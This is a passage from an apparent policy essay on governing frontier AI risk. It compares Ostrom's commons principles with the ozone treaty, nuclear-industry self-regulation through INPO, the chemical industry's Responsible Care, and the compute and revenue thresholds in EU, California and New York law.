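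Stern revises the monitoring principle the most. Valencia's guards answer to the farmers, and this works because the farmers lose when somebody steals water. The biggest users of a global resource are best placed to know how much they take, but they have an incentive to underreport it. Stern therefore wanted monitors who are independent of the heavy users and accountable to everybody affected. For frontier AI, that would mean monitors who answer to the public rather than to the developers, which is far from self-governance in Ostrom's sense.

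Stern also added four principles for problems at this scale:

- Invest in science, partly with money from sources other than the users, so that people know what to monitor.
- Combine scientific analysis with broad deliberation. When the evidence is uncertain, users are tempted to behave as if the most optimistic forecast were correct.
- Plan for institutions to change as knowledge improves.
- Use several kinds of institution together. A private body with no legal powers can still influence a multinational company by publicising its conduct to customers and investors.

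Stern offered this list for the risks of emerging technologies as well as for global resources, treating those risks as a shared hazard. Stern concluded that the principles apply to both with some modification, and that they add self-governing institutions outside government to the usual options of treaties, national regulation and market pricing. But a "yes" from Stern means that a principle makes sense at this scale, which is weaker than evidence that it works. Stern acknowledged that too few global commons have been governed successfully for anyone to derive principles from them the way Ostrom did from villages.

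### Evidence from five large systems

Fleischman, Ban and colleagues (2014), in *Governing large-scale social-ecological systems*, looked for evidence on the principles in the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, the clean-up of the Rhine, Australia's Great Barrier Reef, Indonesia's forests and the Atlantic bluefin tuna fishery. They coded published studies of each case into a database with more than 200 variables. They then compared periods and user groups within each case, and traced the sequence of events, to judge whether a principle had contributed to improvement or decline. The ozone layer, the Rhine and the reef were partial successes, while the forests and the tuna did worse.

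The team studied five cases, which are too few to test eight principles, and it treated its findings as hypotheses. It chose cases that were varied, well documented and familiar to its members. The table lists the findings alongside Stern's judgments.

| Principle | Stern | Fleischman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Not applicable | Moderate support |
| Rules that fit conditions, fair costs | Possibly (fit only) | Support for fit in four cases, for fair costs in three |
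| Collective choice | Yes, for all affected parties | Mixed |
| Monitoring | Yes, by independent monitors | Strong support for watching the resource, weaker for watching users, none for monitors who answer to users |
| Graduated sanctions | Yes | Mixed for sanctions, no clear evidence that graduating them matters |
| Conflict resolution | Yes | No clear evidence |
| Right to organise | Yes, with help from above | No support |
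| Nested enterprises | Yes | Mixed |

The disagreement about boundaries is smaller than it looks. The atmosphere has no useful boundary, but the ozone treaty lists its members and what each may produce, and Fleischman and colleagues found that this kind of clarity helped.

Monitoring the condition of the resource was most closely linked with success. It was thorough in the three better cases and weak in the other two. The paper also reports that the two worst cases both lacked clear membership and nested layers, but its summary table marks both features as present for tuna, one of those two cases. Weak monitoring is therefore the only failing that the table shows in both.

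None of the five clearly supported the idea that monitors should answer to the users. In the local studies, by contrast, such monitors were one of the clearest differences between success and failure. Government agencies and international bodies did most of the monitoring in the large systems, and it often worked. On the Rhine, environmental groups and waterworks associations also monitored. This fits Stern's revision better than Ostrom's original.

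Users' right to make their own rules was not correlated with success either. In 2004 the Australian authorities raised the share of the Great Barrier Reef park closed to fishing from 4 to 34 percent. They consulted fishers but did not give them a vote. Many fishers objected, and the government eventually paid more than A$250 million in compensation to businesses that depended on the reef. Stocks of the targeted fish still increased, although the coral continued to decline for other reasons.

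The abstract lists sanctions and conflict resolution among the principles with support, which is too favourable. According to the body of the paper, the evidence on sanctions is mixed, and there is no clear evidence for conflict-resolution mechanisms, although courts and international negotiations sometimes did a similar job.

Nested layers of governance matter to anyone hoping to scale up Ostrom's ideas. Garrido-Merchán describes them as the principle that turns a local AI commons into an ecosystem. But the Rhine countries and the tuna-fishing countries both placed national regulation inside an international treaty, and only the Rhine treaty led to a large improvement, a much cleaner river.

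The Rhine is the more encouraging comparison for frontier AI. Large firms there reported their own discharges and faced penalties, but nobody monitored or penalised the farmers, and pollution from farmland proved much harder to reduce than pollution from factories. A few large, identifiable companies are therefore easier to govern than many scattered actors, at least when a laboratory can measure what they discharge, as it can with cadmium.

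### How the ozone treaty worked

The Montreal Protocol is the best-known success among global environmental agreements. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland concluded that chlorofluorocarbons, used as refrigerants and spray-can propellants, would drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine. The chlorine would destroy the ozone that protects life from harmful ultraviolet light. Governments agreed on a general framework in Vienna in 1985 and on specific limits in Montreal in 1987. Scientists had observed the ozone hole by then, but a NASA-sponsored panel did not report that human activity was causing the depletion until 1988. DeSombre (2000), in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, called the protocol the first global environmental treaty to address a danger that existed only in theory. Twenty-one countries ratified it at first, and by September 2009 every country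 had.

A fairly small number of companies in the United States and Europe accounted for a large share of emissions. This meant regulators had few companies to target, but it also made it easy for the companies to organise against regulation. Epstein and colleagues point out that, according to commons theory, the companies were more likely to prevail because they were few, wanted the same thing and had a lot to lose, while the countries negotiating against them were numerous and divided.

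The outcome differed because the companies' interests changed. The United States had already restricted some uses of CFCs, which pushed manufacturers to look for substitutes. With stricter American laws on the way, they preferred international limits that would bind their foreign competitors too. DuPont, the major American producer, had invested in substitutes and stood to dominate the market for them, so it went from opposing regulation to supporting it. In DeSombre's account, the switch cost far less than many people had predicted.

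Industry also helped shape the rules. DuPont played a key part in the early negotiations, and industry experts took part in assessing the substitutes. This was collective choice in something like Ostrom's sense, but other parties influenced the process too. Environmental groups from rich and poor countries met in London and united behind a specific proposal, which helped win strict limits and short deadlines. Developing countries, which had done little to cause the problem, got extra time and a fund to pay for new technology. They hold half of the 14 seats on the committee that runs the fund.

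The parties also found a way around the unanimity problem that Ostrom and colleagues described. A two-thirds majority can tighten the limits on any chemical that the treaty already covers. Since the London amendments of 1990, that majority has had to include most of the developed and most of the developing countries. These adjustments bind every party six months after notification, including those that voted against them. In 1987 the developed countries promised to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1999. Later adjustments required them to phase out the chemicals completely by 1996. Adding a new chemical still takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

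By Ostrom's standards, the protocol lacks punishment. According to Fleischman and colleagues, it provides for trade sanctions, but the parties had never used them and compliance was high anyway. Epstein and colleagues report no international sanctioning of any kind and suggest that graduated sanctions may matter less between nations than between villagers. I'm wary of that inference, because the threat of sanctions may have deterred cheating without being carried out, and countries that receive money to comply have less reason to cheat. Compliance was also imperfect. DeSombre described a thriving black market in the banned chemicals, which the parties tried to curb in 1997 by requiring licences for trade.

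Overall, DeSombre considered the treaty both an achievement and a piece of luck. The scientific uncertainty was easier to resolve than in most comparable problems, the chemicals had a limited range of uses, and the main polluters could make money from the replacements.

### Why monitoring did less for the tuna

Atlantic bluefin tuna was also covered by a treaty and studied by scientists. Member countries of the International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas negotiate catch limits for the fish, which sells for very high prices in Japan's sashimi market. Between 1985 and 2007, the eastern stock declined, while the western stock, which had collapsed earlier, stayed low but stable. The coding ends in 2007, so it doesn't show how the commission performs today.

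The commission had data, but its members fought over what the data meant. Tuna cross the ocean, and after decades of research scientists still disagreed about how the eastern and western stocks were related. Governments lobbied for larger catches for their own fleets and routinely ignored or manipulated the scientific advice. Japan, by far the largest buyer, nearly had a veto. Members bargained over quotas every year instead of reaching a lasting settlement.

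Fleischman and colleagues could not say why governments followed the science on ozone but not on tuna. Governments may have been more willing to accept the ozone findings because their countries could respond by switching to another refrigerant, while accepting the tuna findings meant catching fewer tuna.

### Where frontier AI falls

Frontier AI clearly resembles a local commons in only one of Stern's six features, the number of actors. It has a handful of developers, fewer than the number of fishers in almost any fishery Ostrom studied.

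Frontier AI only partly resembles climate change in how aware people are of the damage they may cause. The risk is a by-product of building more capable systems, much as warming is a by-product of driving, but AI developers know far more about the risk than the average driver knows about warming. Their own safety frameworks describe the danger from AI.

The remaining features of frontier AI risk are those of a global problem. The harm could be worldwide, and most of it would fall on outsiders. The leading American companies have a good deal in common, including a legal system, but they share much less with their Chinese rivals, and the American and Chinese governments also compete. Learning from experience is at least as hard as it is with climate change, because models change within months and a catastrophe may leave no second chance.

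The ozone and Rhine cases suggest that having few actors is an advantage. But CFC makers could replace a dangerous product with a safer one and sell it to the same customers, while a frontier developer that has to withhold its best model may have nothing comparable to sell unless it has found a safer way to provide the same capabilities. In that case, it might campaign for strict limits for the same reasons as DuPont, and its competitors would very likely accuse it of trying to shut them out.

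Otherwise, AI developers are more like the tuna fleets. If a test indicates that a model is too dangerous to release, the developer loses the model's revenue by accepting the result, and can nearly always find something in the test to dispute.

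## Have industries with few firms and rare disasters governed themselves?

American nuclear power companies have policed one another fairly well since 1979, backed by a strict regulator. American chemical companies tried something similar from 1989 with much weaker rules, and the companies that took part cut their pollution no faster than those that stayed out. Both industries had the same motive as the tuna fleets to dispute unwelcome findings, but they also had a reason to police themselves, because the public tends to blame a whole industry for one company's disaster.

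### A reputation that any firm can damage

In 2002 the management scholars Andrew King, Michael Lenox and Michael Barnett called this shared exposure a "reputation commons". Barnett and King explain in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008) that it arises when people cannot judge each company on its own record, or find it easier to treat them all alike. The US government, for example, could not work out which companies had contributed to toxic waste dumps, so it charged every chemical producer a fee towards the clean-up.

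An industry's reputation resembles a common-pool resource more than its physical hazards do. It is hard to stop a careless company from benefiting from the public's trust in its industry, and an accident at that company leaves less trust for the others. A dangerous reactor, by contrast, doesn't make other reactors less safe. A company that could lose customers over a rival's accident has a reason to watch that rival, much as Valencia's farmers watch their shared irrigation ditch.

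In Baniak and Grajzl's model, a company that spends more on precautions lowers both the damages it can expect to pay and every other company's expected loss of reputation. Nobody pays it for the second benefit, so it may well spend too little. *Weak links and the management of reputational interdependencies*, a case study of European chlorine producers, instead describes industry reputation as increasingly a weak-link public good, meaning that the worst company largely determines how people see the rest.

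Barnett and King tested whether an accident at one chemical company also hurts the others. They studied 92 accidents at chemical plants and refineries between 1980 and 2000, all of which had injured or killed someone. For each one, they measured how far the share prices of other companies with chemical operations departed from their expected course over the next five days. The effect grew after the gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, in December 1984, which killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. They left Bhopal itself out of the sample as too extreme. An average accident took about 0.3 percent off the value of other companies in the same line of business before Bhopal, and about 1.1 percent in the five years afterwards. Companies therefore had a much stronger reason to protect their shared reputation after Bhopal than before it.

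Reputation has a serious flaw as a motive for safety. King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that a trade association can protect its members by working on public perception without addressing the problem itself, whereas fishers who want more fish next year have to leave some in the sea.

### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards, in addition to stricter official ones. By December the utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit body whose board consists mainly of their chief executives. Its founding chairman said that each company with a reactor licence was now a hostage of every other. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the first in-depth account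 of the change, Rees judges the industry's self-regulation a surprising success.

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO in 2010 as a possible model for the oil industry. At the time, 26 utilities ran 104 reactors at 66 sites, and INPO inspected every site once every two years. Each inspection team has about 20 people. A third are permanent inspectors, a third are on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and a third come from other utilities for that one inspection. The team spends two weeks at the plant and several more weeks preparing and writing the report. They watch the operators handle simulated emergencies and look at how the plant trains its staff and corrects its mistakes. INPO discourages its inspectors from treating the inspection as a checklist, and it doesn't write its reports as checklists either.

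INPO grades each site from 1, the best, to 5. About 40 percent get a 1 and most of the rest get a 2. A 5 triggers a shutdown, and INPO had not given one since the late 1980s. Once a year INPO's president tells the 26 chief executives every site's grade in a private meeting. An executive whose plant gets a 4 has to explain why on the spot, in front of the others. At the dinner afterwards INPO names only the plants with a 1, and a former chief nuclear officer compared being named to winning an Academy Award.

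The grades also affect what a utility pays for insurance. The plants' owners insure one another against damage to their own sites through a mutual company, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which has access to INPO's ratings and charges less for the best-rated sites. An owner that left INPO would have to show that it had equivalent oversight, and would probably lose its cover. No owner had tried this. A separate law, the Price-Anderson Act, covers harm to the public. It limits what operators owe but makes every reactor owner contribute if an accident costs more than the damaged plant's own liability insurance covers.

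Much of this resembles Ostrom's cases. INPO's inspectors answer to the companies they inspect, as Valencia's ditch-riders answer to the farmers. The penalties begin with embarrassment and become more severe. INPO also matches industry salaries, so it can hire people who know as much as the operators, which government inspectorates often cannot do.

But the best-known test of INPO's authority also shows its limits. From December 1984, its inspectors reported serious problems at the Philadelphia Electric Company's Peach Bottom plant, including staff asleep on the job. INPO responded with letters, meetings and further inspections, but the plant kept running until 31 March 1987, when the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered it to shut down. According to the oil spill commission's report, INPO's concerns prompted the order. *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric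 Company* (Stello 1988), a memo by the NRC's top operations official, instead attributes the order to the early results of an NRC investigation. On either account, more than two years of peer pressure had failed to fix the plant's problems.

INPO had more effect once the plant was closed. A panel it convened condemned the company's plan for restarting, and on 11 January 1988 its president, Zack Pate, sent a scathing letter about the plant's management. The utility's president, John Austin (1988), forwarded the letter to the NRC on 29 January, commenting that it raised "no new substantive issues". He resigned five days later. Three Mile Island Alert (2019), a campaign group, quotes INPO's description of Peach Bottom as "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". In the summer of 1988 the NRC fined the company. It was the largest penalty the agency had ever imposed on a utility, according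 to its letter to a Pennsylvania official (NRC, 1988). Rees called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO could appeal to a plant manager's superiors, and everybody knew it could go to the NRC after that.

The industry's record since then is good. By 2010 emergency shutdowns were much rarer, and the oil spill commission reported that the "collective radiation accident rate" had fallen to a sixth of its 1980s level. The commission credited INPO with part of the improvement. We can't tell how much INPO contributed, because every utility belonged to it and there is no comparison group. The NRC was also inspecting the same plants throughout, and owners had a commercial reason to avoid shutdowns.

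Meltdowns are rare, but a large fleet of reactors provides some evidence about how often they happen. About 100 reactors running for 30 years add up to 3,000 reactor-years, and none of them melted down. If each reactor had a one-in-a-thousand chance of a meltdown every year, the chance of seeing none in that time would be only about 5 percent. At one in ten thousand, it would be 74 percent. The record is therefore evidence against the higher rate, regardless of who was responsible for the reactors' safety. Five frontier AI developers would need 600 years to accumulate as much experience.

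INPO has also missed serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost all the way through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Neither INPO nor the NRC had caught it, and the NRC had recently placed the plant in its best category. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, has criticized INPO for inspecting some plants too gently and has questioned whether a body funded by the industry can be impartial. Outsiders cannot easily judge, because INPO shows its grades only to the companies and the insurer, though it warns the NRC when it finds something serious. In 1985 a review commissioned by the utilities recommended naming the best and worst plants, but the industry refused.

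### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

The chemical industry's programme began in Canada after the Bhopal disaster, and the American trade association adopted it in October 1989. Nash observes that American trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that people think lack self-control, cannot be trusted or are inherently unsafe. The chemical industry fitted this description, since the share of Americans who viewed it favourably fell from 30 to 14 percent during the 1980s.

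Responsible Care required its members to accept ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes specified procedures but set no level of performance to reach. King and Lenox note that a company could meet the requirement for "ongoing reduction" of waste by using less paper in its offices. Members graded their own progress, and nobody checked. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and by the time of the study the association had never expelled anyone for falling short.

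King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, using the emissions reports that American manufacturers must file with the government. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted far more than a pound of rubbing alcohol. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size would normally emit in each year and branch of the industry. A company's score depended on how far its plants were above or below that figure.

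Members started out dirtier than comparable companies, as one would expect if some joined to deflect criticism. Each year the average member also improved by about 0.045 points less than a comparable non-member, on a scale where year-to-year changes have a standard deviation of about 0.4. When King and Lenox controlled for each company's fixed characteristics, this difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant, so the study is better evidence that the programme did no good than that it did harm. Emissions from the whole industry fell by nearly half over the decade, but from 1990 the annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and by less than 2 among members.

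Emissions are an imperfect guide to the risk of another Bhopal. King and Lenox left out accidents because they were too rare to reveal much about any one company, but the programme may have done better on them. Between 1988 and 2001, after adjustment for which companies chose to join, members' plants polluted about 16 percent more than comparable plants outside the programme but had fewer accidents. Estimates of that benefit range from 0.7 to 3 fewer accidents a year per 100 plants, depending on the statistical method, but it is still the most encouraging result in the literature for anyone interested in catastrophes.

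Members such as Georgia-Pacific still considered Responsible Care effective, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), and it apparently did protect the industry's reputation. Barnett and King found that after 1989 the damage an average accident did to other companies' share prices shrank to almost nothing. This protection depended on the company that had the accident being a member, but it covered other companies whether or not they had joined. Barnett and King suspect that plant tours and quick, open communication reassured people, although they didn't measure either. If they are right, Responsible Care protected the commons the companies cared about, their shared reputation, and did less for people living near the plants.

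The programme's weakness was that members assessed their own compliance, so from 2005 it required them to be certified by outside auditors. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members' and non-members' plants before and after the change, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions on average. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made a similar comparison of 1,136 plants and found no significant effect on the number or severity of accidents.

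Accidents are so rare that a modest benefit could have gone undetected. Even so, the result is a reason to doubt that outside audits of AI developers will be enough. King and Lenox had suggested that self-regulation needs "informed outsiders" who can also impose penalties. The auditors were outsiders, but they checked whether a company had a proper management system, and a company could have one and still pollute as much as before.

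### Which industry does frontier AI resemble?

| | US nuclear power | US chemicals | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 26 utilities in 2010 | About 1,500, of which 130 to 160 took part | A handful |
| Competition | Weak | Normal | Intense |
| Agreement on good practice | High, with few reactor designs | Shared procedures, no performance targets | Partial and changing |
| Regulator that can stop operations | Yes, and it did | Not as a backstop for the codes | Some powers, mostly new |
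| Shared liability | Mutual insurer, and a joint fund for harm to the public | Not part of the programme | No industry-wide scheme |
| Earlier accident | Three Mile Island | Bhopal | None on that scale |

Frontier AI has even fewer companies than nuclear power, which should make peer pressure easier. In most other respects, it resembles the nuclear industry less than the chemical industry did.

Competition is probably the biggest obstacle. In the 1980s regulation shielded American utilities from most competition, so a utility that lent its best engineers to a struggling neighbour lost little. AI developers sell to the same customers, and an engineer on loan from OpenAI would learn a great deal in two weeks inside Anthropic. The same difficulty came up in the oil industry in 2010, when Michael Bromwich, then its chief federal regulator offshore, warned that companies might not want inspectors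 to see confidential technology. Rex Tillerson of ExxonMobil added that oil companies keep moving to new places and new methods, whereas reactors stay in one place and come in a few known designs. His point about new methods applies even more to AI, because models change faster than oil rigs.

Officials have some means of stopping an AI developer. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, provides for fines and for withdrawing a model from the market. But no American law requires a frontier developer to hold an operating licence like the one that let the NRC close Peach Bottom. The investment banks are an example of what can happen when a regulator is present but leaves the judgement to the firms. In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission let the largest banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. Four years later, in the middle of the financial crisis, the commission's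 chairman called the programme "fundamentally flawed" and ended it.

Timing also counts against self-governance in AI. Both older industries organised themselves after an accident. A likely reason is that before Bhopal, by Barnett and King's figures, other companies' accidents cost a chemical firm very little. An AI developer today might even gain customers from a rival's embarrassment.

### Proposals for AI

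Several people have nonetheless proposed versions of these institutions for AI. SB 813, a California bill introduced in 2025, proposed that the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and its original version would have given certified developers some protection from lawsuits. The founders of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, argued the same year that insurers have good reason to set safety standards and check that customers meet them, as fire insurers did for buildings. Cristian Trout had earlier suggested a closer copy of the nuclear scheme. Developers would be liable for catastrophes up to a limit, whether or not they were at fault, and would have to insure against that liability.

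If there are several private certifiers, developers can choose the most lenient. INPO avoids this problem because it has no competitors. A single mutual insurer would avoid it too, but would struggle with the size of the losses. In the earlier example, a developer has a 1 percent annual risk of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe. A fair premium for full cover would be $100 billion a year, which is more than almost any company earns in profit. A mutual that covered only the first $10 billion could charge $100 million a year. But if the developer then cut corners and its risk rose to 5 percent, its premium would rise by only $400 million, a thousandth of the $400 billion increase in the damage it could expect to cause each year.

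It would do even that much only if the insurer noticed. The nuclear mutual relies on INPO's inspectors, so an AI mutual would need similar inspectors first. It would probably be most useful against smaller and more frequent harms, such as a model that helps criminals break into a bank, because the insurer would soon learn from claims which developers were careless. It seems likely that developers who are careful about break-ins are also careful, to some degree, about losing control of their systems, but this is an open question.

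Independence is another difficulty. The oil spill commission recommended a body like INPO for offshore drilling and insisted that it be separate from the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's lobby, which had long opposed stricter safety rules. But the industry set up its Center for Offshore Safety inside the institute in 2011. AI developers already have a joint body, the Frontier Model Forum, which they created to share safety research and practices. Turning it into an inspectorate would mean giving it power over the companies that fund it.

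Even a strict American inspectorate would not cover Chinese developers. INPO never had this problem, because nobody could run a reactor in the United States without a licence from the NRC. In the Tuck School of Business's *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business*, King doubts that self-regulation will do much for global problems, at least for now. Developers that did submit to inspection could also argue for leniency toward one another, since any delay the inspectors imposed would help a competitor they could not inspect.

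## Who counts as a frontier developer, and can entry be controlled?

Very few companies can build a frontier model, and the cost of chips should keep their number small for some years. But two to seven months after a leading company releases a model, another developer usually publishes one with similar abilities that anyone can download, and from then on nobody can control who uses it. Ostrom's principle of clear boundaries therefore has to cover both the developers and their models, and the developers are much easier to restrict.

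### The fishers and the fishery

In Valencia, one old perimeter determines both who may take water and where the water may go. Elsewhere these are decided separately, so researchers distinguish social boundaries, which define who has rights to a resource, from biophysical boundaries, which define the resource itself. Of the 69 cases that Baggio and colleagues recoded, 60 had a clearly bounded resource and 51 had a clearly bounded group. The two boundaries also appeared together in failed communities more often than other principles did, so they evidently achieve little without the other principles.

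Baggio and colleagues found that clear membership mattered most for mobile resources such as tuna, probably because limiting who may fish is easier than guarding the fish. They offered this pattern only as a starting point. The link with mobility is partly their interpretation, because they analysed fisheries as a single class, from immobile oysters to tuna.

For frontier AI, the social boundary is the definition of a frontier developer. The risk has no physical boundary, so the nearest thing to a resource boundary is a rule about which models are dangerous enough to count. Those models are even more mobile than tuna, because the weights of a very large one fit on a few hard drives.

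Baggio and colleagues also sorted resources by how much fixed equipment they need, and found that monitoring mattered more where people depend on heavy infrastructure such as canals. Frontier AI fits that category during training, which takes an enormous data centre that is as easy to locate as a canal. It no longer fits afterwards, because running the finished model takes far less equipment and can happen anywhere. By analogy, regulators should watch the data centre during training and control membership afterwards, but they can't control membership once the weights are public.

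### Where the law draws the line

Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have mostly defined frontier models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. The EU AI Act, whose rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, presumes that such a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission and can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also give a model below that threshold the same designation, based on criteria such as its abilities or number of users.

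California sets the threshold ten times higher. *California SB 53* (2025), in AGORA's database of AI laws, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a broadly capable model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must publish basic information about its new models and report serious incidents. Only large ones must also publish a safety framework and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

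SB 53 also defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, which is a fairly low threshold. The incident must involve a model that helps make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that the legislature passed in 2025 defined a large developer as one that had spent over $100 million in total on computing to train frontier models, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. It also covered some smaller models that developers train to imitate a frontier model, if the computing cost more than $5 million. The legislature then replaced this spending test with California's revenue test,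 according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The final version also follows California's law on which models it covers, and that law does not mention imitations. The legislature also added a requirement that large developers file statements with a state office and pay towards its costs, according to BillTrack50, a legislation tracker. This comes close to a membership roll with dues, a feature familiar to Valencia's irrigators.

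| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Over 10²⁵ operations | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁶ |
| Revenue test for the heaviest duties | None | Over $500 million | Over $500 million |
| Notable exemptions | Models still in research or prototyping, before they reach the market | None for universities | Academic research; Empire AI, a university computing consortium |

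### What training compute measures

A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per model weight for each token (a fragment of text). Training a model that uses 100 billion weights to process each of 20 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹³, or 1.2 × 10²⁵, operations. That is just over Europe's threshold and about an eighth of California's.

Training compute has advantages as a boundary because a developer can estimate it before training starts, and nobody has to judge how dangerous the model will be. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting by January 2027. The department has to favour definitions that are simple, that developers can apply in advance and that outsiders can verify. Compute does well on the first two criteria, but it is harder for outsiders to verify because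 they would have to know what a company's data centre was doing.

The main weakness is that a fixed number of training operations can produce a more capable model every year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates models' training compute and combines many tests into one score in its capabilities index. The original GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations and scores 126. DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model from December 2025, took a fifth as many and scores 146. Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model from January 2026, scores about the same as xAI's Grok 4, released six months earlier. Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, while Epoch's speculative estimate for Grok 4 is 86 times as many.

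DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 both fall below even the European line. Their successors may well have crossed it, but these two models show that a model can match a recent leader without counting as a systemic risk by compute alone. OpenAI's GPT-5 was among the best models in the world when it came out in August 2025, yet it would fall below California's line by another of Epoch's speculative estimates.

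Distillation widens the gap because a developer can train a small model on a large one's answers and give it much of the large model's ability with a fraction of the computing. The first version of New York's law covered this kind of imitation.

Developers can also get more from a finished model by letting it reason for longer or by running many copies together. Neither the European nor the American thresholds count computing done after training. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found that the new "reasoning" models increased buyers' token use faster than the price per token fell, so a growing share of what a model can do depends on computing that these thresholds leave out.

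As computing gets cheaper, more companies cross a fixed compute threshold with unremarkable models, and dangerous abilities become possible below it.

### Should the law regulate companies instead?

One response is to draw the boundary around companies rather than models. In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued that much of the danger comes from what a company does across all its models, such as how well it guards their weights and how it uses them in its own research. A company also lasts longer than a model, and its accounts are easier to audit than its training runs. A test based on money exempts small businesses and university groups, whatever they train.

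This is closer to Ostrom's social boundary, and it makes sense for duties such as security and audits. But the choice of financial test matters, because revenue measures whether a company can afford to comply, which has little to do with how dangerous its work is. A start-up with $2 billion from investors and no product could train a model far above 10²⁶ operations and still not count as large in California. New York's original spending test would have covered it. The revenue test also lags, since a company whose revenue passes the threshold in March is not "large" until the following January.

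Another objection is that rules for companies don't cover everyone who can modify a model. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can modify them, and most of those people will never have $500 million in revenue. California's legislature acknowledged a version of this problem when it found in SB 53 that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require another law.

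In California and New York, the heaviest duties apply only to a developer that meets both tests. A rich company with a very capable model just under the compute line has no duties at all. Applying the duties to any developer that meets either test would close most of this gap, though it would also cover some companies that pose little danger. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that a federal law require yearly audits of large developers and government testing of the most capable models before release. That approach seems better because it ties the testing to what a model can do, but someone would still have to decide which models are the most capable before anyone has tested them.

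### What chips and capital keep out

Crossing the legal thresholds costs little compared with what the leading developers spend. Suppose an AI chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. Reaching 10²⁶ operations then takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs roughly $140 million. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. A company that spends $140 million on a training run may therefore legally count as a frontier developer while being unlikely to compete with Anthropic.

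Geography narrows the group further. Since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI computing capacity has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026, *The Epoch Brief*). American export controls limit what Chinese companies can buy, and China's own chipmakers have not filled the gap. Epoch AI estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. OpenAI, which benefits commercially from the American lead, calls maintaining it "a frontier safety strategy".

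Some chips get past the controls. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia. At $30,000 each, that would be 100,000 chips. If one company had them all in one place, and they were as fast as the chips in the example above, it could reach 10²⁶ operations in about a month. The company still wouldn't match those that spend $10 billion a quarter, but it could meet the law's definition of a frontier developer.

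Restricting access to chips works better for keeping other developers behind the frontier than for keeping them out. Chinese developers have trained models close to the frontier with a small share of the world's computing power. They then give the weights away, which an ordinary competitor would not do.

### How long a capability stays inside the group

Several teams have measured how far these open-weight models lag behind closed ones, which users can access only through the developer's service. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took each major open-weight release and counted the days since a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score on a general index. Barry made a similar comparison for Epoch in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), using only tests of hacking ability.

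Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs its own hacking tests. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) tested models on 70 short tasks and on simulated company networks, one of which required 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) used harder simulations.

| Open-weight model | Closed model or level it matched | Delay | Measured by |
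|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5.1, general ability | 64 days | Raschka |
| Amazon Ergo | Claude Fable 5, general ability | 175 days | Raschka |
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5, hacking | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Best closed models of the time, hacking | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5, simulated attacks | About 5 months | AISI |

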